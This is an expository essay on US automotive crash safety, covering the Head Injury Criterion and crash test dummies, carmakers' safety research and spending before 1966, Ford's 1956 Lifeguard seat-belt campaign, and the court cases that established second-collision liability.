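The newer rule is stricter about sharp blows and more lenient about long ones, where it would allow a steady 74 g instead of 60 g. To support the leniency, the carmakers' association cited evidence that no skull in the original fracture data had broken in an impact with a HIC duration above 13 ms, and that volunteers had scored over 1,000 against air bags on the 36 ms window without brain injury or fracture. The change made little difference for actual cars. Eppinger and colleagues examined 295 crash tests,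 and the two rules gave the same result in 278 of them.

### How dangerous is a score of 700?

The risk curve behind the limit comes from 54 head impacts, mostly drops onto flat surfaces, sled tests into windshields and drops of helmeted heads. The lowest score that broke a skull was 450, and the highest that did not was 2,351, so people's skulls clearly vary a lot. Eppinger and colleagues give the fitted curve as

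P(fracture) = N[(ln HIC − 6.964) / 0.847]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. It puts the risk of a skull fracture at 31 percent for a score of 700, and the same formula gives 47 percent for the old limit of 1,000.

Fenner and colleagues, however, report a risk of only 5 percent at 700, from an analysis that seems to have used much the same impacts. This sixfold disagreement about the risk at the legal limit probably comes from the statistical method, since with 54 data points the low end of the curve depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. Eppinger and colleagues' method uses every impact, which is a reason to prefer their 31 percent, but both estimates are rough.

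Most new cars did much better than the limit. In 40 compliance tests of 1996–1999 models, the average HIC for drivers was 222, which implies a fracture risk of about 3 percent. But according to figures presented at Fenner and colleagues' workshop, a HIC of 230 carries a 50 percent chance of mild brain injury, so a car can pass easily in a crash that would leave its driver concussed.

### Building a dummy that responds like a body

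A crash test dummy is an instrumented mechanical stand-in for a person. An early one was Sierra Sam, which Samuel Alderson built in 1949 for testing ejection seats and which was larger than 95 percent of men. Alderson later made dummies for General Motors and Ford. General Motors found the available models unsatisfactory, so in 1971 it combined the best parts of two makers' designs into Hybrid I, which had the size and weight of an average man. It shared the design with its competitors and brought out Hybrid II a year later. NHTSA lost a court case in 1972 over how loosely it had specified its test dummy, and in 1973 it made an agreement with General Motors for a better one, which became Hybrid III.

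Harold Mertz, a former student of Patrick's who had joined General Motors, helped to create the dummy. Researchers hit cadavers, recorded how they responded, and then adjusted the dummy until it responded in about the same way. For the head, they had dropped embalmed cadaver heads onto hard and padded surfaces and swung a pendulum at unembalmed ones. King notes that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, so the designers had only an approximate target to match. A dummy's head is a metal shell with a soft vinyl skin. The shell does not bend as a skull does, so the designers have to tune the stiffness of the skin to get the right response.

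The injury limits for the neck were based on very little data. Mertz and Patrick tested volunteers up to the point of pain and cadavers beyond it. One small cadaver suffered ligament damage when its head bent backwards with a moment of 47.5 newton-metres. They scaled this up to 57 newton-metres for an average man, which became the limit for backward bending. Forward bending caused no injuries, so they set that limit at the highest moment they had reached, 190 newton-metres.

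Laboratories also have to know that one dummy gives the same readings as another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. Subpart E—Hybrid III Test Dummy* requires that a head dropped from 14.8 inches record a peak acceleration between 225 and 275 g. The head lands at about 6 mph, and its skin has to stop it in roughly 3 mm. The exponent in HIC magnifies differences in acceleration, so two heads at opposite ends of the permitted range would have HIC scores about 35 percent apart in this drop if their pulses had the same shape.

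In the full test, engineers crash a car with dummies in it and compare the dummies' readings with limits. Besides the head limit, NHTSA's 1999 proposals for an average man included limits of 60 g of chest acceleration, 63 mm of chest compression and 10 kilonewtons of force along the thigh bone.

### Women and children

Because crash tests were designed around an average man, the limits for everyone else had to be calculated. The Hybrid III family grew to include a dummy of a small woman, 152 cm tall and weighing 50 kg, but Eppinger and colleagues had no data comparing the strength of women's and men's skulls. Based on size alone, a small woman could tolerate a higher head-injury score than an average man. They guessed that women's lower bone density would cancel this out and kept the limit at 700 for all adults.

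There were almost no cadaver data for children, because law and public opinion made such tests nearly impossible. Researchers instead scaled the adult limit by formula, and the result depended on what they assumed about a child's head. For a one-year-old, the equivalent of the adult 1,000 was 1,344 if only size mattered, 138 if bone stiffness did, and about 660 if the soft joints between the skull bones did. NHTSA eventually proposed 390 on the 15 ms window, which is a reasonable compromise but far from a measured limit.

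### Head rotation

HIC measures only straight-line acceleration, but AGARD's *Impact Head Injury* (1997), the proceedings of a NATO meeting, attributes diffuse brain injuries, including widespread damage to nerve fibres, to rotation. How rotation causes this damage is still unclear. Young, Rule and colleagues (2015) describe two theories in *When Physics Meets Biology*. In one, neighbouring tissues of different density move at different rates and shear apart. In the other, the brain twists around the relatively fixed brainstem, and stress concentrates where the skull holds the brain most tightly.

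James Newman, a biomechanical engineer, rejected HIC altogether. In *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing*, Newman (1980) argued that the concept is invalid because no general relationship links the motion of the head to the injury inside it. Twenty-five years later, most participants at Fenner and colleagues' workshop agreed that HIC did not belong in crash-helmet standards. They also heard evidence that a blow to the side of the head does harm at about half the level of a blow to the front, a difference that a single limit does not account for.

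HIC's defenders can reasonably reply, at least for cars, that measuring straight-line acceleration also partly measures rotational acceleration, because the two usually rise together, as Newman himself told the workshop. An analysis of 17 racing crashes found that HIC was nearly always proportional to both. The engineer John Melvin also thought HIC was useful in cars, where nobody knows beforehand what the head will hit or how hard. The two accelerations stop rising together when a glancing blow spins the head.

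A crash can produce a low HIC even when the head rotates fast. In a 2019 test for NHTSA, a moving barrier struck the side of a 2018 Honda Accord at 62 km/h. The driver dummy's HIC was 53, less than a tenth of the frontal limit. Its score on the Brain Injury Criterion, a newer measure that compares the head's rotational speed with critical values, was 0.81, where 1 means the rotation has reached the critical level.

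### Newer dummies and computer models

NHTSA researchers derived the Brain Injury Criterion from computer models of the head, which divide the brain into thousands of elements and calculate how much each one stretches. They checked the models against measurements of brain motion and scaled the injury thresholds from animal experiments. Later researchers combined reconstructed football collisions with volunteer and primate data, and again found that measures fully describing rotation predict brain injury better. These methods reduce the need for new animal tests, though the thresholds still depend on old ones.

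The THOR dummy, the successor to Hybrid III, has a more flexible, humanlike spine and many more sensors. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented the design of THOR-05F, a small female version whose shape and responses are based on data from women. The earlier small female dummy was largely a scaled-down male dummy.

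## What did carmakers do and spend on crash safety before 1966?

Carmakers contributed to much of the early research on human tolerance. Ford paid for Wayne State's first tests of foreheads against steel in 1954, and Charles Gadd, who devised the forerunner of the Head Injury Criterion, worked for General Motors (GM). The charge that the industry neglected crash safety until Congress stepped in is therefore not entirely right. It is much truer of some companies than others, and truest of GM, which made about half of the country's cars.

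Most of the detail about the 1950s comes from Ronan, who wrote for the federal safety agency and plainly sides with Ford against GM. Ronan relies on a 1955 magazine article and on Joel Eastman's *Styling vs. Safety*, a history of the industry's safety record from 1900 to 1966. Quillette's account of the 1965 Senate hearings leans towards GM.

### Ford and Chrysler

A. L. Haynes, Ford's executive safety engineer, had worked in aviation for eight years before joining the company in 1945. In 1951, he and Fletcher Platt, who managed Ford's traffic safety work, began a crash-injury research project. Like Cornell, they studied what forces act on a person's body in a crash and how to redesign the parts of the car it hits so that the body can withstand those forces. Ronan calls this a radical change, because carmakers had not previously conceded that crashes were bound to happen and that design could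 make them less harmful.

In February 1954 Haynes took his first results to the committee that planned Ford's products. Collision tests had convinced him that the steering wheel, door locks and instrument panel needed protective designs. Robert McNamara, who ran the company's Ford Division, supported him, and the committee let him expand the work. The 1956 Fords, which went on sale in September 1955, had stronger door latches, a mirror with a plastic backing and a steering wheel whose hub sat six inches below the rim. Seat belts and padding were optional. Ford took a little over four years to go from starting the research to selling the parts.

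According to Ronan, Cornell researchers credited the new steering wheel with halving chest injuries, but Nader wrote in 1958 that tests had failed to establish any advantage, because the driver would still collapse the rim down to the hub. Both could be right about different crashes. A rim that resisted firmly over the full six inches would stop a driver from 30 mph at an average of about 60 g, a third of the figure for the hard dashboard in the earlier example. If the rim folded easily, the driver would hit the hub at most of that speed.

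Ford's best-known research, in 1955, compared 81 cars with seat belts and 81 without. The researchers matched the cars by make, weight, year and where the occupants sat. They also matched the crashes by type, speed, point of impact, duration of the main force and how often doors opened. Injuries of any degree were about 60 percent lower with belts.

Matching the crashes was a strength of the study, since people who wear belts may also drive more carefully and have milder crashes. But 81 pairs is a small sample. If, for illustration, 40 people in the unbelted group and 16 in the belted group were injured, with one person per car, the reduction would be 60 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 75 percent. The study was therefore good evidence that belts helped, but only weak evidence of how much. ACIR and California's later estimate of 35 percent covered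 only major and fatal injuries, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

Ford also wanted Cornell to continue its work and offered ACIR a large grant to study belts, door latches and padding. John Moore, ACIR's director, turned the money down because a grant from a single company might make the results look biased. Haynes then arranged for Moore to see executives at Chrysler and GM. Chrysler immediately agreed to match Ford's grant, so ACIR received $600,000 from the two companies over three years.

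If they split the grants evenly, Ford paid about $100,000 a year. That was a lot of money for ACIR but very little for Ford, which set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for the 1956 models to promote safety. This was about 24 times its share of the three years of grants.

Chrysler seems to have done less of its own research on belts, but it acted on research done elsewhere. James Zeder, its engineering vice-president, acknowledged the work of Cornell, the Indiana State Police and the University of California, and thought conclusive answers about belts might be many years away. Chrysler decided to sell belts anyway, and announced in April 1955 that its dealers would install them for customers who wanted them. It was the first major carmaker to offer belts since Nash in 1949.

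### General Motors

When Moore asked GM to join the other two, Charles Chayne, its engineering vice-president, told him that the company had no interest in the project. Moore appealed to Alfred Sloan, the honorary chairman, and then to Harlow Curtice, GM's president, but neither would overrule Chayne. GM contributed only from 1958, and then indirectly, when the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, took over the grants. Quillette recounts that in 1965 GM's leaders listed crash-injury research with Cornell among the company's contributions to safety. The claim was true by then, but it omitted GM's earlier refusal.

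GM also disputed Cornell's findings. A reporter asked Howard Gandelot, the company's safety engineer, about the evidence that crashes were throwing people out of cars and that this doubled their risk of injury. Gandelot replied that he didn't know what to believe, and suggested that many of these people had probably opened the door themselves to get out quickly. This is hard to believe, because a car that hits a wall at 30 mph stops in about a tenth of a second, too quickly for anyone to reach for a handle. Some people may have jumped before the impact, but Tourin later found that ejection was far more common in violent crashes than in mild ones, as one would expect if the crash were opening the doors.

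Some of GM's safety research was about roads. Kenneth Stonex represented GM on a 1965 television programme, described by Historic Films, that invited safety engineers from four carmakers to answer their critics. He had cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the pavement at GM's proving ground, and wanted the same done on public roads. In his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader pointed out that three or four engineers could do all this work and that taxpayers, not GM, would pay for the roads. That explains why the research appealed to GM, but the research was still sensible, because a driver who leaves the road is much better off if there is no tree to hit.

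By 1965 GM was also using crash sleds, dummies and high-speed film to study collisions. Its position had therefore changed a good deal since 1955, so evidence from that year does not represent the whole period.

### The 1955 committee report against seat belts

In 1955 the manufacturers' association set up a committee, chaired by Gandelot, to decide whether the industry needed an official position on seat belts. Ford did not belong to the association but took part at Gandelot's invitation. Engineers from Ford, Chrysler, GM, American Motors, Studebaker and Packard signed the report.

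The committee concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving", which was true but irrelevant, since nobody proposed them mainly as a driving aid. Its main argument was that recommending belts would be unethical until engineers knew whether they protected wearers in a major collision or caused further injury. It also thought that carmakers had no legal justification for selling belts, even as an option.

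The committee had a minor point about the evidence, since Cornell's reassuring study of light-plane crashes covered only survivors. But it applied its ethical test only to installing belts. Leaving them out also injured people, and by then ACIR had published its evidence on ejection. Even if belts killed a few people in extreme crashes, they could save many more in moderate ones. The committee needed to weigh those deaths against the lives saved, and it avoided doing so by asking for certainty about major collisions.

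The committee cited experiments at Ohio State University as evidence of harm. Researchers had drugged dogs, belted them into a cage and dropped it. Autopsies showed swelling of the heart, bleeding in the heart muscle, congestive heart failure, inflamed stomachs and internal bleeding. Gandelot said these findings had deeply impressed the committee.

Other engineers criticized the experiment. One pointed out that the restraints were window-washers' belts, strapped across the dogs' stomachs. A car's lap belt should lie across the hips, where bone can take the load, so at most the experiment showed what a badly placed belt might do. Another engineer suggested that Gandelot was deliberately emphasizing extreme impacts to draw attention away from the far more common moderate ones. Moore told a House subcommittee in 1956 that Cornell, in all its years of studying restraint, had found no basis for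 thinking that belts themselves caused injury.

Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the committee's findings, although some of their own engineers had signed them, and the association never published the report. Ronan takes this story almost entirely from an article by Harold Mehling, published in *Bluebook* magazine in October 1955 while the dispute was still going on. The outline seems sound, but the reasons people gave in private come from Mehling's reporting alone. The unpublished report argued against seat belts, so the industry was not hiding proof that its products were dangerous, and keeping the report private probably helped to sell belts.

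The manufacturers' association did more harm over standards. In November 1954 the American Standards Association, which draws up voluntary standards for many industries, met with belt makers, insurers and car companies to begin work on a standard for car seat belts. The manufacturers' association objected that this was premature and would duplicate work by the Society of Automotive Engineers, though it admitted that the society would not finish until the late 1950s. The standards body found no consensus and dropped the project. The society published recommendations in November 1955, so the delay was much shorter than the manufacturers' association had expected.

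Buyers had no easy way to tell a strong seat belt from a weak one. Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union put 39 brands through tests devised by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and two-thirds failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts that GM offered on new Chevrolets and Pontiacs. GM had begun offering belts in late 1955, after Ford did and within about a year of warning that belts might injure people.

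### The $1.25 million and the $193 million

GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, and its president, James Roche, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on July 13, 1965. *General Motors contributions to automotive safety* (Donner and Roche, 1965) contains the prepared statements in which they made the company's case. They did much worse under questioning, which the second part of the U.S. Senate's *Federal role in traffic safety* (1966) covers.

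Senator Robert Kennedy asked how much GM spent each year on safety research. Donner answered that the company did not know how to add it up because the spending was scattered across so many activities. Pressed further, Roche estimated that GM had spent about $1.25 million the previous year. Kennedy then asked for the company's profit, and after some hesitation the two men gave it as $1.7 billion. The research estimate was about 0.07 percent of that profit.

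Donner and Roche tried to explain that the $1.25 million covered only research outside the company, but they could not give a total. GM later calculated a total of $193 million a year, 154 times as much. An editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that Kennedy had also attacked the whole industry for spending only $8 million in 1965 on studies towards a safe car.

The table divides each figure by US road deaths in the same year, about 48,000 in 1964 and 49,000 in 1965. GM gave the larger of its two figures as an annual sum, and the table uses the 1964 deaths for both GM figures.

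| Figure | What it covers | Per road death |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 million | GM's safety research outside the company | $26 |
| $8 million | The whole industry's studies towards a safe car | $163 |
| $193 million | GM's safety research, testing, engineering and driver training | $4,020 |

(GM made only about half of the cars, so one might fairly double its two figures.)

In a 1958 article, Nader contrasted the progress that independent researchers had made on less than $5 million with the "glacier-like" movements of the carmakers. He counted nearly 500,000 road deaths between 1938 and 1954. That is roughly $10 of independent research per death, although the spending and the deaths do not cover exactly the same period. He also noted that the Cornell-Liberty safety car had cost a tiny fraction of what Buick spent on advertising in a year.

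The $1.25 million clearly understates GM's effort, because a carmaker does most of its research itself and this figure leaves out GM's own sleds, dummies and engineers. The sum was small compared with GM's profit but large to the people who received such grants, at about three times ACIR's annual budget in the mid-1950s. On the eve of the hearings, GM had given another $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for traffic safety research. Kennedy called the gift a publicity stunt, and the timing makes that easy to believe, but the university could still use the money for research.

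The $193 million is too high because it counts too broadly. Nearly every part of a car affects safety, so "engineering" could include ordinary work on brakes, lights, tyres and steering that GM would have done anyway to sell cars. The figure also includes driver training, which has nothing to do with crashworthiness. GM calculated it after a public humiliation, when it had reason to count generously. If $8 million was even roughly right for the whole industry's studies of safer cars, most of GM's $193 million must have gone on something else.

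GM's spending on research into how its cars injured people probably lies between the two figures, but a much more precise estimate would require a breakdown of the larger one. Even with perfect accounts, spending would be a poor test of neglect, because a company can pay for good research and not use it.

Donner's inability to name a total is weak evidence by itself, since few companies keep their accounts by purpose. It was more damaging that, as Time reported, none of the GM executives at the hearing had seen a Cornell survey that critically compared the company's door hinges with those of other makes. They did not need spending records to know about the survey, and outside researchers had been pointing to doors as a leading source of injury for more than ten years.

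### Which charges hold up?

The best-documented form of neglect is the refusal of outside data, and almost all the evidence for it is about GM. That evidence spans ten years and includes Chayne's refusal to support ACIR, Gandelot's theory about the doors and the unread survey of 1965. Ford and Chrysler were paying for the same data and using it.

Slow adoption across the whole industry is also well documented. In 1938 a writer in the journal *Safety Engineering*, whom Nader quotes, urged carmakers to design interiors so that a passenger tossed around would "get an even break". In 1954 an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, could find no significant engineering contribution to motorists' safety since about the start of the Second World War. He credited the industry with safety glass and all-steel bodies in the early 1930s.

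GM defended slow adoption as a policy. In testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, Donner said that devices such as the seat belt had to remain optional until "a very high proportion of the customers" chose them, unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. He gave turn signals as a precedent, since nobody had wanted to pay for those at first either. The comparison is weak because drivers use turn signals every day and soon learn their value, while most people who buy a seat belt never have the crash that would show them its value.

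Carmakers adopted some safety features much faster than others. Stronger door locks reached the 1956 models within about two years of ACIR's first results, which is quick for a change to a mass-produced car. Collapsible steering columns did not arrive until 1967. Nader exaggerated when he wrote in 1958 that the safety features of 1956 and 1957 had "largely disappeared". Ford kept its safety package for 1957, though without additions, and Garrett's crash records show that carmakers kept the better locks. The Transportation Research Board also credits the industry with gradually reducing the most obvious hazards before federal regulation.

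Events in 1964 and 1965 suggest that carmakers could have moved faster. Congress authorised the agency that buys the government's vehicles to require padded dashboards, stronger windshields and other safety equipment. According to Quillette, carmakers grumbled and then adopted nearly everything that doctors had been asking for, on all their cars. Nader wrote in his book that the agency had weakened its standards until they mostly endorsed options already on sale. If he was right, the charge of slow adoption is stronger, because the companies were already selling the equipment and needed only a large customer's order to make it standard.

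There is less evidence that carmakers withheld results from before 1966. The clearest case is about roofs and comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that Nader founded. In April 1966, a GM memorandum on design goals recommended testing roofs by dropping them onto a surface at a sharp angle, which puts a heavy load on the front corner pillars. In 1971, when the federal agency was writing its roof standard, GM argued for a much gentler angle. A company may reasonably set itself a higher goal than it thinks the law should require of every carmaker, but the regulator would have wanted to know which test GM's own engineers considered proper.

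Carmakers did serious research on crash injury before 1966, although they are often accused of having done none. Ford's programme alone shows this, and even Nader wrote that the industry had many highly skilled safety engineers, whose suggestions were repeatedly passed over for those of the stylists.

The other concerns Ronan's calculation that a ten-year delay in adopting seat belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. It uses Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, and assumes that everyone would have worn them. If only a third had, as in the study by ACIR and California, Ford's estimate would give about 67,000 unnecessary deaths over the ten years. Even that figure assumes that every car on the road, old or new, could have had belts from the first day.

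## Why did carmakers not do more?

Carmakers usually answered that safety did not sell. They could point to two experiments, by Nash in 1949 and Ford in 1956. Ronan gives most of the figures for both.

Nash fitted seat belts to 40,000 cars and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. George Romney, president of American Motors, which had absorbed Nash, told Congress in 1957 that customers had wanted the belts taken out. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), GM became convinced that the effort was a waste of money because Nash and Ford had found that buyers were removing belts.

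The 2.5 percent usage rate is very low, but it is weak evidence of what informed buyers would do. Nash fitted belts for people who had not asked for them, without a serious campaign to explain what they were for, at a time when most people thought it safer to be thrown clear in a crash. The result does show that fitting belts was not enough to get most people to wear them.

### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

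In 1956, Ford instead left belts optional and advertised them heavily. It sold the new latches, steering wheel and mirror, along with the optional belts and padding, under the name "Lifeguard". Putting five belts in each of the 1.5 million cars it hoped to sell would have cost Ford about $37.5 million, roughly five times what it set aside to promote safety.

Ford devoted a third of its advertising budget to safety and had John Moore of ACIR introduce the new models on national television. Another broadcast showed a crane lifting a car off the ground by a seat belt. Ford also sent its dealers brochures that compared photographs of crashed Fords and Chevrolets.

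Ford later compared the demand for its safety options with the first-year demand for other options:

| Option | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it in its first year |
|---|---|
| Safety padding (1956) | 45% |
| Automatic transmission (1951) | 25% |
| Seat belts (1956) | 14% |
| Tinted glass (1952) | 6% |
| Power steering (1953) | 4% |

The comparison makes demand for belts look stronger than it was, because power steering and automatic transmissions presumably cost much more. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* lists belts as a $9 option, while Ronan puts the price of a fitted pair at about $30. The two prices agree if $9 bought one belt, because two belts plus Ford's $12 charge for installing a pair come to $30. Another estimate of demand is lower, at 11.2 percent of buyers instead of one in seven.

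Either figure may understate how many people wanted belts, because Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. McNamara told a House subcommittee in 1956 that demand had far exceeded expectations. Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. Still, at least six in seven buyers went without belts, despite the most expensive safety campaign the industry had ever run.

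Ford's safety campaign was short. The company's sales held up well against Chevrolet's until late December 1955, when GM began to pull ahead. In late January Ford's management told its publicists to play down safety in favour of performance and styling. New advertisements followed in March, and by late summer they did not mention safety. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars".

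### Did safety cost Ford sales?

Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Ford's share should have fallen if its safety advertising had driven away large numbers of buyers. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that the campaign was a sales disaster.

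We cannot tell from these shares what would have happened without the campaign. GM had restyled its Chevrolets for 1956 and Ford had hardly changed its cars, so Ford expected a bad year. Safety may have made up for the dated styling or made no difference. The annual figures also combine a few months of safety advertising with a longer period after Ford had dropped it, and include the company's Mercury and Lincoln cars.

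Some Ford Division officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected. The industry made about 6.1 million cars that year, so those sales would equal 3.3 percentage points of market share. Without them, Ford's share would have been about 25 percent, the same as in 1953. The officials' estimate is plausible, but they were judging their own division's campaign against their own forecast.

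The sales record therefore contradicts the claim that safety hurt Ford, but it doesn't show that safety helped. A Ford executive watching Chevrolet pull ahead in January 1956 didn't have the annual figures and couldn't separate the effect of safety from that of styling. Dropping the safety campaign was an understandable commercial decision, but it was much harder to justify citing the campaign for the next ten years as proof that buyers rejected safety.

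By contrast, Volvo, a much smaller Swedish company, made the three-point belt, which crosses both the lap and the chest, standard in its cars in 1959 and let competitors use the design. By Volvo's own figure, seat belts have saved over a million lives. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Volvo acted nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, and credits the move with helping to make Volvo one of the world's best-known car brands. Arbel uses the story to argue for rewarding AI companies that invest in safety.

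Volvo is a good counterexample to the claim that no carmaker could afford to put safety first, but it is weaker evidence of what GM could have done. In a Ford survey, 14 percent of buyers of the 1956 Ford said safety was their main reason for choosing it. A small company can do very well by appealing to a minority of that size, but GM had to appeal to half the market.

### Fear of mentioning crashes

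Many older executives at Ford, some of whom had come from GM, thought that any mention of accidents was bad for sales, and so did GM's leaders. Nader wrote that a seat belt constantly reminded people of the risk of an accident and led them to expect more safety from their cars (quoted in Gringhuis, 1969, *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed*).

This fear would have affected GM more than Ford. Suppose that talk of crashes cut total sales of 6 million cars by 1 percent and moved another 1 percent of the market from GM to Ford. GM would lose about 30,000 sales because the market shrank and 60,000 to Ford. Ford would lose about 17,000 sales and gain 60,000. A campaign that was bad for the industry could still be good for Ford. The companies' conduct in 1955 fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that talk of crashes reduced car sales. The industry built about 15 percent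 fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but car sales fall for many other reasons.

GM reportedly also acted on the fear. Nader wrote that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, Harlow Curtice, telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales to object strongly to the safety campaign. He added that GM executives appealed to Ernest Breech, Ford's chairman, and to two other senior Ford men who had once worked for GM. They reportedly argued that the campaign was harming people's attitude to driving and so the whole industry's sales.

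Ronan accepts this account, citing Nader and two doctoral dissertations from the early 1970s, but offers no letter or first-hand testimony from the people on the call. The alleged call came in the same month that Chevrolet began to pull ahead, so Ford had a good commercial reason to change its advertising whether or not anyone at GM had complained. Time's *First Among Equals*, a profile of Curtice, reported that Ford executives who used to play golf with friends from GM now barely nodded to them. This makes it less likely that Ford changed its advertising as a favour to GM, but GM was a much larger competitor and could still have put pressure on Ford.

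There is better evidence that the industry lacked competition. Romney, who also said that the public did not want belts, told a Senate antitrust subcommittee that GM and Ford should be broken up. Time reported that he wanted to split any company with more than 35 percent of its industry's sales. Romney ran a smaller competitor and stood to gain, but GM was far above his limit. Because GM had half the market, its reluctance to do more mattered more than any other carmaker's.

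Carmakers may also have coordinated their delays. The Pop History Dig describes a 1969 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. This was only an accusation, and it concerned a different technology. On seat belts, at least, the association had failed to keep its members and Ford to a common position in 1955.

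### Blaming drivers and doubting belts

Many engineers in the industry sincerely shared the three Es' emphasis on drivers and roads. Kenneth Stonex of GM told a conference in 1967 that improving the driving environment would bring many times the benefit he could foresee from changing the car. But as Gringhuis points out, improving roads does not prevent carmakers from improving cars. Blaming the driver also does not help the passengers.

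But Stonex had written in 1962 that two-car collisions were so common that engineers had to evaluate how a car's structure performed in them. So by then at least one of GM's senior safety engineers accepted the basic premise of crashworthiness. The belief that drivers were at fault helps to explain why the industry started late, but it is a poor explanation for why carmakers did not do more in the 1960s.

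Doubt about the evidence was reasonable up to a point. Charles Chayne, GM's engineering vice-president, said that belts "just define where you will fold under pressure". He told a House subcommittee in 1956 that designing a new part was easy, but that selling it before testing it adequately put drivers and others at risk. That is a sound engineering principle, and the many belts that broke in Consumers Union's tests that year support it.

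GM did little to resolve its doubts about seat belts, and had refused to support ACIR, which was collecting the data GM needed. Those doubts were also no reason to keep a sharp dashboard knob or a rigid steering column. Nader quoted GM's Harry Barr as saying that Chevrolet's tests had found no problem with its steering columns, despite Cornell's findings about steering wheels.

### What buyers could judge

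Buyers could see a car's styling in the showroom and feel its power on a test drive, but they couldn't see how it would behave in a crash. Many also feared that a seat belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, though ACIR found fire in only 0.2 percent of injury-producing accidents and submersion in 0.3 percent, which made both far rarer than ejection. Other objections were more accurate. All the belts that Consumers Union tested stained cloth to some degree, and fastening a belt on every trip was a nuisance.

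Nader blamed the industry for this ignorance, arguing that it had never given the public the information or the competition needed to demand a safe car. Ford's experience partly supports him, because people evidently could learn about safety when a company spent money explaining it. A month after the 1956 models appeared, a national survey found that almost 60 percent of car owners understood what the Lifeguard features were for and associated them with Ford.

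A company that pays to teach buyers about safety cannot keep all of the benefit. Once Ford had taught people what a seat belt did, its competitors could sell belts too, and by late 1955 GM was offering them. This gives each company a reason to wait for another to go first. Buyers' ignorance is a more convincing explanation than indifference, since 45 percent of Ford's customers were willing to pay for padding once Ford offered it and told them why it mattered.

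### GM's defence

Donner had told the Senate, in GM's defence, that customers should accept a feature before it became standard. For belts, this is a serious argument, because an unworn belt protects nobody and Nash had charged 40,000 buyers, directly or indirectly, for belts that nearly all of them ignored.

The argument is much weaker for padding, door locks and steering columns, which work without any effort from the driver. Another weakness is that selling a feature as an option raises its price. A belt cost a carmaker about $5 but averaged about $10 in the shops, and fitting belts took two or three hours. In the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick, the belt had to pass sharp metal edges at the base of the front seat, which could cut through the webbing unless the installer bent or trimmed them. Low demand under those conditions is weak evidence of how customers would have received belts fitted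 at the factory.

GM eventually acted without waiting for customer demand. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* reported that GM responded to pressure from Congress by making six features, most of them previously optional, standard on all its 1966 cars, including padded dashboards and rear seat belts. *Manufacturer's Liability for an "Uncrashworthy" Automobile* (Commons, 1967) adds that most 1967 models got collapsible steering columns and dual brakes only after congressional hearings had made a law inevitable. Engineers must have started work on the columns well before then, so Congress may have sped up their introduction more than caused it.

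### Weak legal liability

Carmakers also had little reason to fear lawsuits. To win a negligence case, an injured person had to prove that the manufacturer owed them a duty of care and had harmed them by failing to meet it. Courts had long accepted such a duty for defects that caused a crash, such as a wheel that collapsed. They were much less willing to extend it to designs that only made a crash's injuries worse.

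Commons describes several obstacles. Some judges hesitated to find fault with a design because a design defect was harder to prove than a mistake in assembly. Manufacturers could argue that they had no duty to protect people against obvious dangers, such as collisions. They could also argue that they only had to make a product safe for its intended use, and that crashing is not an intended use of a car.

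Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, challenged this position in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1956. Starting from the doctors' idea of the second collision, he argued that carmakers were negligent if they failed to protect people from the unreasonable risk of being thrown around inside a car. He also argued that carmakers' engineers had a duty to build the safest practicable car because they knew more about car safety than anyone else. He thought injury lawyers should sue carmakers. According to Quillette, Nader, then a law student, telephoned Katz in delight, having never thought of using injury law to reform the industry.

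Ten years later, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Katz's argument in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966). Roy Evans was killed when another car hit the left side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon and the side collapsed onto him. The station wagon had an X-shaped frame with no rails along its sides, and his widow argued that side rails would have given more protection. The court upheld the dismissal of her case before trial, holding that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. The judges noted that GM also knew people might drive its cars into water, but nobody thought it had a duty to fit pontoons. They said legislatures should decide whether carmakers had to build cars in which it was safe to collide.

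One of the three judges dissented. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected the majority's reasoning. Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. The solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres, so it took the impact early and passed it straight to the driver. GM argued that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during a collision.

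The Eighth Circuit answered that people drive cars on crowded roads, where collisions are "statistically inevitable". It cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in a crash that injures or kills someone. The court said manufacturers had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, though they did not have to build a car that was crash-proof or could float. They would be liable only for the harm that a bad design added. If a crash would have broken a driver's arm in any car and a badly designed steering shaft also fractured his skull, the manufacturer would owe damages for the skull fracture but not the arm. GM objected that dividing the harm this way would be hard, and the court replied that juries regularly did something similar.

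The ruling let Larsen's case go ahead but did not decide whether the Corvair's steering was defective. The two courts also applied different states' laws, Indiana's and Michigan's, so neither decision overrode the other. But *Larsen* prevailed over time. In *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* (1976), the court called it the landmark decision on second-collision liability, and the Seventh Circuit overruled its own decision eleven years after making it.

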